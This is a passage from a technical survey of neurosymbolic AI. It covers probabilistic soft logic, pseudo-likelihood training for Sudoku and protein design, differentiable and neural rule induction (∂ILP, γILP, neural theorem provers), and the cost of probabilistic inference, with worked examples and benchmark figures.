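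This search is a convex optimization problem because each shortfall is a convex function and no weight is negative, so a solver can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. Rules without a weight become linear constraints that the solution must satisfy. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (Dickens, Pryor and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the whole problem as a quadratic program, for which fast general solvers exist.

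For the two documents, with squared terms and a weight of 1 on the classifier's predictions, the energy is

E = (a − 0.9)² + (b − 0.4)² + 1.5 (a − b)²,

where a and b are the truth values of "A is about biology" and "B is about biology". Setting both derivatives to zero gives a + b = 1.3 and a − b = 0.125, so a = 0.71 and b = 0.59. The values have moved towards each other and their average is still 0.65, whereas in the Markov logic network the average rose to 0.77. The 0.59 is a degree of truth and not a probability, and a weight of 1.5 has a different effect in the two systems.

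Without the squares, every common value between 0.4 and 0.9 has the same energy, so the problem has no unique solution. Dickens and colleagues add a small quadratic term that makes the solution unique. On their benchmarks, predictions changed by less than 1% across a wide range of sizes for this term, while inference became up to 45 times faster.

### Where the network's scores go

*NeuPSL* extended PSL in 2022 with atoms whose truth values come from a neural network. Dickens and colleagues distinguish two main ways to use them. The network can fix the values of the target atoms. This leaves a smaller problem to solve, but the rules can't correct the network's mistakes. Or its outputs can act as a prior, like the 0.9 and 0.4 above, which strong enough rules can override. In visual Sudoku, where some cells contain images of handwritten digits, a weighted rule ties each cell's digit to the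 classifier's output, and an unweighted rule forbids repeats.

The energy also provides the training signal. Where the lowest energy is differentiable with respect to a network output, its derivative equals that of E with a and b held fixed at the solution. For document A this is 2 × (0.9 − 0.7125) = 0.375, and for B it is −0.375. A training step that lowers the energy therefore moves the two outputs towards each other.

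Training the rule weights only to give the correct labels a low energy can push every weight close to zero, which gives wrong labels a low energy too. Dickens and colleagues saw this collapse on Cora, a network of 2,708 papers on seven topics. Training on the energy of the correct labels alone reached 54.3% accuracy. Subtracting the energy of the model's predicted labels from the loss raised this to 74.2%, and a loss that compared the predictions with the correct labels reached 81.1%.

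Two other systems build on Markov logic and let neural networks compute some of the terms inside the exponential. In relational neural machines, the developer writes the rules, and training sets their weights along with those of the network. Marra and colleagues note that these machines approximate the likelihood locally and relax the search for the most probable world. Neural Markov logic networks use neural networks to score small groups of atoms, so they can discover which combinations matter. The developer doesn't have to write rules, but the trained model has no rules that a person can read.

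### Citation networks, Sudoku and road scenes

Dickens and colleagues tested NeuPSL on Citeseer and Cora with 20 labelled papers per topic and a rule that two linked papers tend to share a topic. Accuracy rose from 65.1% with the neural network alone to 66.5% with NeuPSL on Citeseer, and from 80.9% to 81.8% on Cora. The gains were statistically significant but small, probably because the network already combined each paper's features with those of the papers linked to it. The 5% improvement on citation networks reported in the 2022 paper was over other neurosymbolic methods.

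The same rule was more useful as a training signal when labels were scarce. In the next table, the network makes the predictions alone, and only its training differs.

| Share of training labels | Cora, labels only | Cora, labels and rules | Citeseer, labels only | Citeseer, labels and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87.6% | 87.2% | 76.1% | 75.9% |
| 10% | 80.9% | 82.0% | 68.6% | 69.7% |
| 5% | 75.0% | 78.9% | 64.6% | 66.1% |

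With all the labels, the rule no longer helped, and accuracy was slightly lower, though by less than the variation between data splits.

Hard constraints have a more visible effect. On visual Sudoku with 30 handwritten clues per puzzle, the network alone read 97.6% of digits correctly, and its readings obeyed the rules in 70.2% of puzzles. With the rules, NeuPSL read 99.4% of digits correctly and obeyed the rules in every puzzle, because its solver can only return readings that do. Dickens and colleagues also required every truth value to be exactly 0 or 1 here, which removes the convexity that makes PSL fast.

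Predictions can also obey every rule and still be wrong. If the network's errors were independent, it would read all 30 clues correctly in only about 48% of puzzles (0.976³⁰), so roughly a fifth of its boards would contain a mistake that breaks no rule. The difference is clearer in driving videos, where a detector's object labels should satisfy 243 requirements, such as that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. Adding NeuPSL raised the share of frames that satisfied all of them from 27.5% to 100%, but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only rose from 0.457 to 0.461.

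NeuPSL returns the best assignment but not the probabilities of individual atoms, because computing those would require the partition function Z. A system that needs the probability that a pedestrian is present, not just whether the best assignment includes one, requires a different method.

### Training without the normalizing constant

Pseudo-likelihood, which Julian Besag proposed in 1975, replaces the probability of a whole world with the product of the probabilities of each variable's value given the values of all the others. Suppose documents A and B are both about biology. Given A's topic, the odds that B is about biology are (0.4 / 0.6) × 4.48 = 2.99, which is a probability of 0.75. Given B's topic, the probability that A is about biology is 0.98. The product is 0.73, compared with the exact probability of 0.66 in the table. For n documents and K topics, training needs n sums of K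 terms instead of one sum of Kⁿ terms.

This approximation fails badly when the rules are strict. Suppose a network has to learn the rules of Sudoku from solved grids by predicting each cell from the other 80. The other eight cells of the row already determine the answer, so once the network has learned the row rule, its loss is almost zero and it gets almost no training signal for the column and box rules. But a real puzzle has many empty cells, and the row rule alone can't solve it.

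Defresne, Barbe and Schiex (2023), in *Scalable Coupling of Deep Learning with Logical Reasoning*, introduced a version of pseudo-likelihood that can learn such constraints. Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues (2025) explain this version in *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving*. They named it the Emmental pseudo-likelihood, after the cheese with holes. For each cell, training ignores ten other cells chosen at random. When some of those are in the same row as the cell, the row leaves several candidates, so the model also needs the column and box rules to predict the value. A small penalty on nonzero outputs discourages unnecessary rules.

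For every pair of cells, the network outputs a table with a score for each pair of digits. These tables form a pairwise graphical model, which is related to a Markov logic network, but each of its terms involves only two variables. Training does not use a solver, but at prediction time an exact solver searches for the complete grid with the lowest total score.

After about three and a half minutes of training on 100 solved grids, the system solved all 1,000 test puzzles in each of ten runs. These puzzles had 17 clues, the fewest that can determine a unique solution. Ordinary pseudo-likelihood solved none of the test sets. A purely neural method, the recurrent relational network, had reached 96.6% after training on 180,000 grids. On a newer set of extremely hard puzzles, the system reached 100% after training on ten puzzles with 99 variants of each. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a neural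 network from 2025, reached 55% with 1,000 puzzles and 1,000 variants of each.

The model also learned the correct rules. When Defresne and colleagues converted its learned costs into strict prohibitions, they got exactly the 810 pairwise constraints of Sudoku, so its success extends to any Sudoku puzzle. The comparison with neural networks somewhat favors the method, because Sudoku consists entirely of constraints between pairs of cells, the only kind this model can represent.

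Images make the task harder. For visual Sudoku, the researchers trained a digit reader and the rules together on 9,000 grids, without labels for the clue images. Training now required calls to a solver to fill in the missing clue values.

| | Digits read correctly | Grids correct before the solver changes any digit | Grids correct at the end | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent transformer | 99.4% | 74.8% | 59.0–75.6% | 5.1 hours |
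| Earlier neurosymbolic method | 99.6–99.7% | 90.7–93.1% | 92.2–94.4% | 4.7 hours |
| Emmental pseudo-likelihood | 98.8% | 69.3–72.9% | 92.1–93.4% | 3.2 hours |

The digit reader was the weakest of the three, and the solver made up for it by changing digits that conflicted with the learned rules. These results aren't comparable with NeuPSL's 99.4%, because that figure is calculated over single images instead of whole grids and NeuPSL was given the rules and the digit labels.

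### Protein design

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of 20 natural kinds, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Designers often start from a desired shape and look for a sequence that will fold into it. Defresne and colleagues treat this like a Sudoku with 20 symbols, where each position in the chain is a cell and the shape determines which positions interact. Their neural network takes the distances between positions as input and outputs a 20 × 20 table of costs for each pair of nearby positions. There are no known rules for checking the result, and many sequences fit the same shape.

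Defresne and colleagues trained on about 17,000 proteins and tested on 1,200 others, measuring the share of positions that matched the natural sequence. The median was 45.1% with ordinary pseudo-likelihood and 48.4% with the Emmental version. They suggest that tight spots in a protein rule out large amino acids, and that the ordinary version can't learn such prohibitions.

On a set of small proteins, the learned costs matched the natural sequence at 33.0% of positions, compared with 17.9% for the energy function of Rosetta, a widely used physics-based design program. The comparison somewhat favours the learned model, because it trained on natural sequences and the test measures resemblance to them, while a different sequence may fold just as well. The model is also limited by its pairwise costs, which can only approximate the interactions among many atoms at once in real proteins.

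Scale is less of a problem. Marra and colleagues report that pseudo-likelihood training now handles samples with several thousand interacting amino acids. A designer can also add requirements after training, such as a limit on the protein's charge or on how often an amino acid occurs, and the solver will enforce them without changes to the network.

Defresne, Dessaux and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative Neuro‐Symbolic AI for Protein Sequence Design*, used this separation in a system called EffieDes. They argue that the usual generators, which choose amino acids one after another, can't plan ahead for interactions between distant parts of the chain. EffieDes instead searches the pairwise model with an automated reasoning program. The preprint of the same work describes laboratory tests in which pairs of designed sequences folded into the same shape but assembled selectively. They also designed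 a nanobody, a small antibody fragment, that binds its target from an immune-evasive form of SARS-CoV-2 with nanomolar affinity, meaning tightly even at very low concentrations.

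## Learning the rules as well as the facts

In most of the systems described so far, a programmer wrote the rules. Defresne and colleagues' system learned the constraints of Sudoku, but as tables of costs between pairs of cells. Inductive logic programming searches for rules with variables, which also apply to objects that never appeared in training.

As in the Lego example, the learner looks for a set of rules H, the hypothesis, that together with the background facts entails every positive example and no negative one. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, use even numbers as an example. The background contains `zero(0)` and facts such as `succ(0, 1)`, which link each number to the next. The positive examples are `even(0)`, `even(2)` and so on, and the odd numbers supply the negative ones. One solution is:

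```
even(X) :- zero(X).
even(X) :- even(Y), succ2(Y, X).
succ2(X, Y) :- succ(X, Z), succ(Z, Y).
```

If a network supplies the background facts, an example can fail because a rule is wrong or because the network misread the input. Abductive learning corrects misreadings by keeping the rules fixed, and ordinary ILP corrects rules by treating the facts as certain. A system that must learn both the rules and the facts can do neither. *Abductive Knowledge Induction From Raw Data* (Dai and Muggleton, 2020) illustrates the problem with images of the digits 1, 2 and 3 and the label 6. If the network reads the digits correctly, both "add the digits" and "multiply the digits" fit the label. If it reads them as 2, 2 and 3, "multiply the last two digits" also fits, and training the network on that rule would reinforce the misreading.

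### Giving every candidate rule a weight

Evans and Grefenstette's system, ∂ILP (differentiable ILP), turns the search for rules into gradient descent. It works as follows:

1. The developer writes a template, which sets the number of extra predicates the system may define, how many additional variables each rule body may contain, and whether the body may use learned predicates.
2. The system generates every rule that fits the template. Each rule has two atoms in its body and no constants, and each learned predicate has at most two rules.
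3. Every possible pair of rules for a predicate gets a trainable score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. The system runs forward chaining, which starts from the facts and repeatedly adds whatever the rules imply. A rule's conclusion gets the product of the values of its two body atoms. If several objects could fill an extra variable, the largest product counts.
5. Each pair of rules contributes the larger of its two results, and the system averages over all pairs according to their weights. After a fixed number of rounds, it compares the values of the examples with their labels and adjusts the scores.
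6. After training, the learned program consists of all rules with a weight above 0.1.

A small example shows how the weights move. A network gives `parent(a, b)` a probability of 0.9 and `parent(b, c)` 0.8, and there are two candidate rules, one right and one wrong:

```
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Z).
```

For simplicity, each rule has its own weight, and both weights start at 0.5. For `grandparent(a, c)`, the right rule gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The wrong rule gives 0, because the network gives `parent(a, c)` a probability of 0. The prediction is 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36. For the negative example `grandparent(a, b)`, only the wrong rule contributes, so the prediction is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

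| Weight of the right rule | `grandparent(a, c)`, true | `grandparent(a, b)`, false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.648 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0 |

Both examples favour the right rule. With the loss −log(prediction) on the positive example, the derivative with respect to the right rule's score is w − 1, where w is the rule's weight. This derivative is −0.5 at the start. The factor 0.72 cancels out, so uncertainty about the facts doesn't weaken the signal for choosing the rule. It does limit the prediction, which can't rise above 0.72 unless the network becomes more confident.

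Training the network at the same time is risky. In this example, the derivative of the prediction is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 with respect to `parent(a, b)` and 0.45 with respect to `parent(b, c)`. It is 0.5 with respect to `parent(a, c)`, because the wrong rule would derive the desired answer directly from that atom. The positive example therefore gives the largest gradient to a parent link that doesn't exist. Evans and Grefenstette avoided this in their main image experiments by training a digit classifier beforehand and freezing it.

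### What ∂ILP can learn, and its memory cost

Evans and Grefenstette ran ∂ILP 200 times on each of 20 small tasks, with different random starting weights each time. It learned a correct program in every run on 11 of the tasks, in 96.5% of runs on grandparent, and in only 10% of runs on "Fizz", where the goal is to identify multiples of three. A developer can compensate for failed runs by repeating the training and keeping the run with the lowest loss. This is safe here because the system can only express general rules, so a program that fits the training data usually works on new data too. The Fizz rules, learned from the numbers 0 to 6, are correct for numbers of any size.

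The success rate depended heavily on the operator used for "and". Replacing the product with Gödel's minimum lowered it to 61% on the grandparent task. The Łukasiewicz operator lowered it to zero, because its gradient is zero when the two values add up to less than 1.

∂ILP's main advantage over symbolic ILP is that it tolerates errors. Under the strict definition of ILP, a single mislabelled example can rule out the intended program. ∂ILP only minimizes a loss, and when Evans and Grefenstette swapped the labels of 10% of the examples, its test error stayed at or close to zero on five of six tasks. It also coped with uncertain input from the frozen digit classifier. One task was to learn from pairs of images whether the left digit was smaller than the right. ∂ILP still did well with 70% of the number pairs missing from training, while a plain network got steadily worse as the number of missing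 pairs grew. A plain network that has seen that 2 is less than 3 and 3 is less than 4 has no rule for inferring that 2 is less than 4.

Memory is the main obstacle. For a learned two-place predicate with one given predicate, a template without extra variables yields 8 candidate rules, and a template with one extra variable yields 58, so the system has to weight 8 × 58 = 464 pairs. The largest part of the computation stores

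3 × n × |C| × (number of rule pairs)

numbers, where |C| is the number of objects and n is the number of possible atoms, at most |P| × |C|² + 1 for |P| predicates. With two predicates and 100 objects, that is about 2.8 billion numbers, or 11 gigabytes at four bytes each. With 1,000 objects it is a thousand times as much. Evans and Grefenstette first tried weighting single rules, which takes much less memory, but that version got stuck on the harder tasks. They therefore allowed predicates at most two arguments and left out the larger standard datasets.

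They consider the need for a template the key weakness of ILP systems, including their own, because a well-chosen template already contains part of the solution. In an outside test, *Rule Learning by Modularity* (2022) found it very hard to make ∂ILP and a related system, dNL-ILP, learn the intended rule even for a toy example.

### Matching symbols by similarity

∂ILP treats `grandpa` and `grandfather` as unrelated symbols. *End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Rocktäschel and Riedel, 2017) introduced neural theorem provers, which give every predicate and constant a trainable vector. These provers keep Prolog's backward search and its handling of variables but replace the test for identical symbols with a score, a method called soft unification. In the paper's experiments, the score for two symbols is e^(−d), where d is the distance between their vectors, so identical symbols score 1 and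 the score approaches 0 as the distance grows.

Suppose a program contains `father(abe, homer)`, `parent(homer, bart)` and the rule `grandfather(X, Y) :- father(X, Z), parent(Z, Y)`, and the query is `grandpa(abe, bart)`. Prolog would fail because the program has no clause for `grandpa`. If the vectors for `grandpa` and `grandfather` are 0.2 apart, the prover can use the rule with a score of e^(−0.2) = 0.82, and the two facts then match exactly. A proof's score is that of its weakest match, so this one gets 0.82. The prover also matches the query directly against `father(abe, homer)`. If `grandpa` is 1.5 away from `father` and `bart` is 1 away from `homer`, the two scores are 0.22 and 0.37, and this proof gets 0.22. The query's score is that of its best proof, 0.82.

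For the system to learn rules, the developer adds some with unknown predicates, such as `r(X, Y) :- s(X, Z), t(Z, Y)`. The predicates r, s and t start as arbitrary vectors. Training moves them so that proofs of known facts score high and proofs of other, randomly chosen atoms score low. A person can then read the rule by replacing each vector with the nearest known predicate. If r ends up near `grandfather`, s near `father` and t near `parent`, the system has learned `grandfather(X, Y) :- father(X, Z), parent(Z, Y)`. The developer still chooses the pattern of variables, as in ∂ILP.

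Rocktäschel and Riedel used these provers to fill in missing facts in four knowledge bases and beat ComplEx, a leading purely neural method at the time, on three of them. The provers need a lot of computation because almost everything matches. As *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2020) explains, the prover enumerates all proof paths and keeps only the best score. With 1,000 facts, a rule with two conditions has a million paths, whereas Prolog would follow only those that match exactly. The thesis *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing* (2017) identifies this amount of computation as the main obstacle.

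### Searching for the rule and the reading together

Dai and Muggleton kept the search discrete. Their system, Meta-Abduction, is a Prolog program that tries to prove each training example and can do three things with a goal. It can derive the goal from background knowledge, assume a fact about the images that would make it true, or add a new rule built from a general pattern. The system alternates between two phases:

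1. It looks for the combination of rules H and digit readings z that explains the labels and has the highest score, P(H) × P(z | images). The network supplies the second factor.
2. It trains the network on the chosen readings, and the improved network then guides the next search.

The factor P(H) favours short programs. It is 6 / (πc)², where c is the size of the program, so it is 0.152 for a program of size 2 and 0.038 for one of size 4. The longer program scores higher only if it makes the readings more than four times as probable as the shorter one does.

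The assumed facts keep the search manageable. For three images with the label 6, the system uses the rule "add the digits" to assume that the first two digits add up to some number N and that N plus the third digit is 6. No digit can then be greater than 6. If the network is confident that the first two images show 2 and 3, the third must show 1, even if that image is unclear. The system also abandons any partial proof that is already less probable than the best complete proof found so far.

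The experiments used 3,000 sequences of two to five handwritten digits, labelled with their sum or their product. Meta-Abduction was given rules for adding, multiplying and comparing two numbers and for processing a list, but it had to learn which operation produced the labels. A standard recurrent network read 9.8% of single digits correctly, about the same as guessing. DeepProbLog, which had the complete program and only needed to learn the digits, did not finish training on the sums within 72 hours. Dai and Muggleton report that their system was more accurate than these competitors and needed less data. The learned programs are ordinary Prolog, so the system could reuse them as background knowledge, and in a sorting task it used a predicate it had learned in an earlier, smaller task.

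Other researchers run the network first and the rule search afterwards. αILP, which Shindo and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses an object recognition model to turn images into atoms, searches for promising rules, and then trains weights for them. This is simple, but it requires a recognition model already trained with labels for the concepts that the rules will use. *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* calls this "label leakage".

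### Rules from raw signals and images

In *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs*, Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2025) avoid concept labels with NeurRL, a system that forms its own concepts. NeurRL cuts a time series into short overlapping pieces and groups similar pieces into clusters, each of which is a "pattern". It also divides the series into about ten regions. Each atom means that a particular pattern occurs in a particular region, and a network learns to combine the atoms into rules that predict the class of the whole series.

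Each unit in this network has weights that add up to 1, and its output is max(0, s − 0.5) / 0.5, where s is the weighted sum of its inputs. If two atoms have a weight of 0.5 each, the unit outputs 1 when both are true (s = 1) and 0 when only one is true (s = 0.5). The unit therefore computes "and", and its large weights show which atoms belong to the rule.

On 13 public time-series datasets, the extracted rules had a mean accuracy of 84.2%, the network they came from 89.1%, and an earlier method based on characteristic subsequences 85.9%. The five-point gap between the rules and the network means the rules leave out part of what the network uses. Some of the rules are easy to understand, though. One rule assigns a heartbeat recording to the positive class if the signal falls between time points 15 and 25 and rises between 30 and 40. It had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.89.

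These rules describe a single series and contain no relations between objects. In *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*, Gao, Soldà and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to relations with a system called γILP. They replaced the numbers in ∂ILP's tasks with images of handwritten digits and gave the learner no digit labels. γILP groups the images into ten clusters, substitutes clusters for the variables in candidate rules, and checks which atoms hold. Training adjusts the clusters and the rules together.

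γILP learned correct and complete rules for predecessor, odd, even and less-than. For the multiples of three and five, its rules were correct but missed some cases, because the full rules need at least four and six variables, more than it could handle in the time allowed. The system still received reliable facts about which image follows which in the number sequence, so it only had to recognize that different images show the same digit. Learning the relations from pixels as well would be considerably harder.

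### Invented predicates and their names

A learner often needs a predicate that the vocabulary doesn't contain, such as `succ2` in the program for even numbers. Creating one is called predicate invention. It can make a program much shorter. If the background has only `father` and `mother`, a direct definition of `grandparent` needs four rules, one for each combination. ∂ILP allows two rules per predicate, so it had to find another way:

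```
target(X, Y) :- pred1(X, Z), pred1(Z, Y).
pred1(X, Y) :- father(X, Y).
pred1(X, Y) :- mother(X, Y).
```

A reader can quickly see that `pred1` means "parent". Invented predicates can also be useful in later tasks. In the Fizz task, ∂ILP invented predicates for "three more" and "two more". When Evans and Grefenstette then gave it both to learn the multiples of five, it combined them into "five more".

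But training does not favour readable definitions. One program that ∂ILP found for less-than defined it by chaining `succ`, as a person might. Another was also correct, but it used an invented predicate that held for the pairs (n + 1, n) for every n from the left digit upwards, then checked whether the right digit appeared in one of those pairs. Both programs have the same loss, but a reader has to work through the second one's rules to find out what its invented predicate means. Evans and Grefenstette also note that programs get harder to read as they grow and include more invented predicates.

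In a further experiment, ∂ILP also learned how to translate the classifier's hidden layer into digits. For the predecessor task, it mapped every image of a digit n to the symbol 9 − n, which let it use `succ` for predecessor. The answers were right and the rule looked sensible, but every symbol had the wrong meaning.

γILP asks a language model for names. Gao and colleagues tested it on Kandinsky patterns, artificial pictures of coloured shapes, with 30 pictures for training and 30 for testing. The learned rules contain placeholders, such as `p1(T)`, where T stands for a cluster of shapes. The language model looks at sample shapes from the cluster and describes what they have in common. For pictures with at least one red object, γILP learned two rules, and the model described the clusters as red squares and as red circles or triangles. Merging the two gives the correct rule, that a picture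 belongs to the class if it contains a red object. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and o3 gave the same descriptions.

A rule with a clear name can still be incomplete. A more difficult pattern required two pairs of objects with matching shapes, one pair with matching colours and the other with different colours. γILP reached 75% accuracy, compared with 67% for GPT-5 classifying the pictures directly. Guessing would give 50%. The results for all the methods are the best of ten runs, so they overstate typical accuracy. The final rule, `same_shape_and_different_color(X, Y)`, is easy to read and covers every positive picture, but it ignores the pair with matching colours and so accepts some negative pictures.

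### Inducing rules without retraining

All these systems start from scratch on every new problem. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (Phua, 2026) presents Neural Rule Inducer, a model trained once, on about four million random logical formulas, that then proposes rules for new datasets. To make this possible, the model ignores variable names and describes each variable by 18 statistics, such as how often it is true among positive and among negative examples. A decoder then fills eight slots, each with a combination of conditions, and the resulting rule classifies an example as positive if at least one combination holds.

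Phua tested the model on 14 public datasets, using a fifth of each to induce a rule and the rest to measure its accuracy. The model averaged 69.7%, against 82.7% for the best of eight methods that trained on each dataset separately. For diabetes, the induced rule "glucose and age both above the median" was 68.0% accurate, slightly better than all the trained methods. On a dataset of car evaluations, the model reached only 51.2%, against 94.2% for the best competitor. Twelve of the datasets had more variables than any formula the model was trained on, which probably accounts for part of the overall gap.

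On artificial problems where the true formula was known, the model recovered it in 99.5% of cases when the formula had a single condition, but in only 24.0% when it had four combinations of three conditions each. The predictions were still at least 85% accurate, so a rule can predict well without being the one that generated the data. The model is more useful when labels are unreliable. With 30% of the labels flipped, it was 87.4% accurate, while a decision tree and the rule learner RIPPER fell to about 70%.

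The model's main limitation is that it handles only yes/no properties of single examples. It can learn that fever and cough together indicate flu, but it can't express the grandparent rule, which needs variables for three different people. Phua lists support for relations as future work.

### Event rules from video

*XLOG* learned the proximity predicate mentioned earlier from the answers of rules, as part of an attempt to learn rules for events in surveillance videos, such as two people meeting. The system searched for rules that matched the label for each moment, using either a hand-set distance test or a trainable network as the predicate `close`. It found the same two rules in all three rounds of cross-validation. Under these rules, two people are meeting if they are close and either both inactive or both active. The mean F1 score was 0.791 with the hand-set test and 0.828 with the network.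 The two versions had identical results in two rounds, so the network's whole advantage comes from the third.

The developers then turned to the Event Calculus, a logic for reasoning about time. Its rules state when a situation begins and when it ends, and the situation continues in between. This left the search only a handful of positive moments in each round. In tenfold cross-validation, it reached an F1 score of 0.733 with the hand-set test but 0.001 with the network, because nine of the ten rounds accepted no rule containing the learned predicate. The predicate was reasonable in the one round that used it. It was always right when it classified two people as close, though it detected only 27% of such cases. The search rejected the predicate in the other rounds because it missed most of the few events to be explained.

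The developers compared the 25 meeting events in the standard version of the video collection with the original annotations and found three duplicates and one event made by splicing videos together. Two videos appeared in both the training and the test file. The F1 score for meetings fell to zero, even with the hand-set test, when they removed the duplicates and kept all videos of the same scene on the same side of each split. One group of related scenes contained 1,323 of the 1,812 frames with a meeting, and the rule learned from it covered none of the other 489. Earlier systems scored between 0.735 and 0.887 on the uncleaned collection, so some of their success may also come from recognizing familiar scenes.

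On 3,548 labelled rendezvous between ships, *XLOG* found that weighting the selected rules raised the F1 score by 0.065 compared with accepting or rejecting each rule.

### Language models as a source of hypotheses

Most of the effort in ILP goes into searching for candidate rules, and a language model can shorten the search by proposing rules directly. Peng and colleagues' ILP-CoT (2025) does this with a multimodal language model. A wrong proposal does little harm because the ILP engine can run each rule on the background facts and count the positive and negative examples it covers.

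Suppose a model proposes the usual grandparent rule from the names `parent` and `grandparent` alone. If `parent(X, Y)` in this dataset means that Y is the parent of X, while `grandparent(X, Z)` means that X is the grandparent of Z, the rule derives the pairs in the wrong order. Only testing against the examples reveals the mistake. The engine finds that the rule covers no positive examples and rejects it. Phua raises a related objection, that a language model may build hypotheses from notions that don't correspond to anything measurable in the data.

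To test whether models can induce rules without help from the relations' names, Gao and colleagues replaced those names with random strings in the digit-image tasks. The table gives recall, the share of positive cases that the correct rules covered.

| | Predecessor | Odd | Even | Less than | Multiples of 3 | Multiples of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
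| o3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| γILP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | incomplete | incomplete |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had found correct and complete programs for the symbolic versions of the tasks, so either the images or the missing names must explain the difference. GPT-5 solved all six tasks, including the two that were too long for γILP, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-5. On problems of this size, a language model is therefore a better source of rules than a differentiable search. However, the tasks are small, and the rules for even numbers or multiples of three appear in many textbooks, so a model may recognize the pattern from a few facts even when the names are hidden.

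## Keeping inference affordable

A probabilistic program has to calculate the probability of each answer, whether a programmer, a search or a language model supplied its rules, and this can take far longer than running the neural network. Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024) timed both in *KLay*, using the path-finding task on 12×12 Warcraft maps. On an ordinary processor, one training pass over 128 maps took 0.24 seconds in the network and 11.5 seconds in the circuit for the rules.

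### Where the time goes

Inference has four steps, and each can become the bottleneck:

1. Grounding the program replaces variables by objects. The rule `path(X, Z) :- path(X, Y), edge(Y, Z)` has three variables, so 100 objects give a million instances.
2. The engine collects the proofs of the query. If ten towns all have direct roads to one another, 109,601 routes connect any two of them without visiting a town twice, and each route is a proof that a path exists.
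3. The engine compiles the proofs into a circuit. For adding two numbers of one, two and three digits, Maene and colleagues' circuits had 776, 12,660 and 1,015,867 nodes.
4. The engine evaluates the circuit, in time proportional to its size.

An engine that stores its circuits repeats only the last step during training. *XLOG* reports that this made training on digit addition 2.74 times faster.

Valentin and colleagues separate the time these steps take from the time it takes to run the rules on known concept values. A computer adds 2,835 and 1,204 almost instantly, but working from images of two four-digit numbers is difficult because they have 10⁸ possible readings, thousands of which can give the same sum.

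### Why exact inference has no fast general method

Weighted model counting is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in #P, a class of counting problems that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1979. Suppose every atom in a formula has probability 1/2. With n atoms, all 2ⁿ assignments are equally probable, so multiplying the weighted model count by 2ⁿ gives the number of assignments that satisfy the formula. A fast method for weighted model counting would therefore also count the solutions of any logical formula. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula has any, because anyone who knows the number also knows whether it is zero. That decision problem is NP-complete, and every known method for it takes exponential time on some inputs.

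Sudoku illustrates the scale of the problem. Each cell of a 9×9 grid shares a row, column or box with 20 others, so 81 × 20 / 2 = 810 pairs of cells must differ. There are 9⁸¹, or about 2 × 10⁷⁷, ways to fill the grid with digits, and 6.67 × 10²¹ of them obey the rules. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) reports that no known exact compiler can turn these 810 constraints into a manageable circuit in reasonable time. Sentential decision diagrams, the circuits that DeepProbLog uses, work for 4×4 grids but fail for 6×6 grids, which need a compiler that puts fewer restrictions on the circuit.

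The figure of 6.67 × 10²¹ comes from a mathematical analysis, and it is enough to compute the weighted count only when every digit is equally probable in every cell. A network instead gives each cell its own probabilities. Solving a single puzzle is much easier than weighted model counting, because a solver can stop at the first valid grid, while counting has to add up the weights of all of them.

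### Keeping only the best proofs

Scallop, a language based on Datalog, attaches a tag to every fact and updates the tags as rules derive new facts. *Scallop* (2023) lists 18 built-in kinds of tag: four for true-or-false reasoning, six for probabilities and eight that also carry gradients. One widely used kind stores at most k proofs for each fact. When two rules derive the same fact, the engine merges their lists of proofs and keeps the k most probable. When a rule combines two facts, the engine joins each proof of one with each proof of the other and again keeps the k most probable. It calculates the final probability from the proofs that remain.

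In the example with the sum 3, the two proofs have probabilities 0.42 and 0.04. With k = 1, the engine returns 0.42 instead of 0.46, and the graded label for the first image changes from "91% a 1" to "100% a 1". The error can be much larger early in training. A hundred pairs of two-digit numbers add up to 99, and an untrained network gives all of them about the same probability, so k = 3 keeps about 3% of the total probability. As Valentin and colleagues point out, k limits the number of proofs but not the error, which depends on how much probability the discarded proofs had.

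A single proof can be enough when the true explanation is a single chain of facts. The Pathfinder task asks whether a dashed line connects two dots in an image. A network estimates the probability of a link between each pair of neighbouring squares of a grid, and a recursive rule like the one for `path` above joins these links into paths. *Lobster* (Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that keeps only the most probable path between two squares. It reached 87.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for purely neural methods. On a harder set of images, it reached 89.5%, compared with 49.8%.

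Valentin and colleagues got less encouraging results on sums with k = 3. Accuracy on two-digit numbers averaged 82.6%, with a standard deviation of 21 points, compared with 91.0% for exact inference. On identifying plants from three features of a leaf, however, keeping a few proofs took 5.5 minutes and exact inference in Scallop took 55.5 minutes, and both were 77% accurate.

### Circuits on graphics processors

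Neural networks run fast because a graphics processor (GPU) performs thousands of identical operations at once. A compiled circuit is irregular, with each node taking its own small set of inputs. In the largest circuits that Maene and colleagues generated, fewer than one in a million of the possible connections between layers were present. Earlier researchers had concluded that such circuits were too sparse to run well on a GPU.

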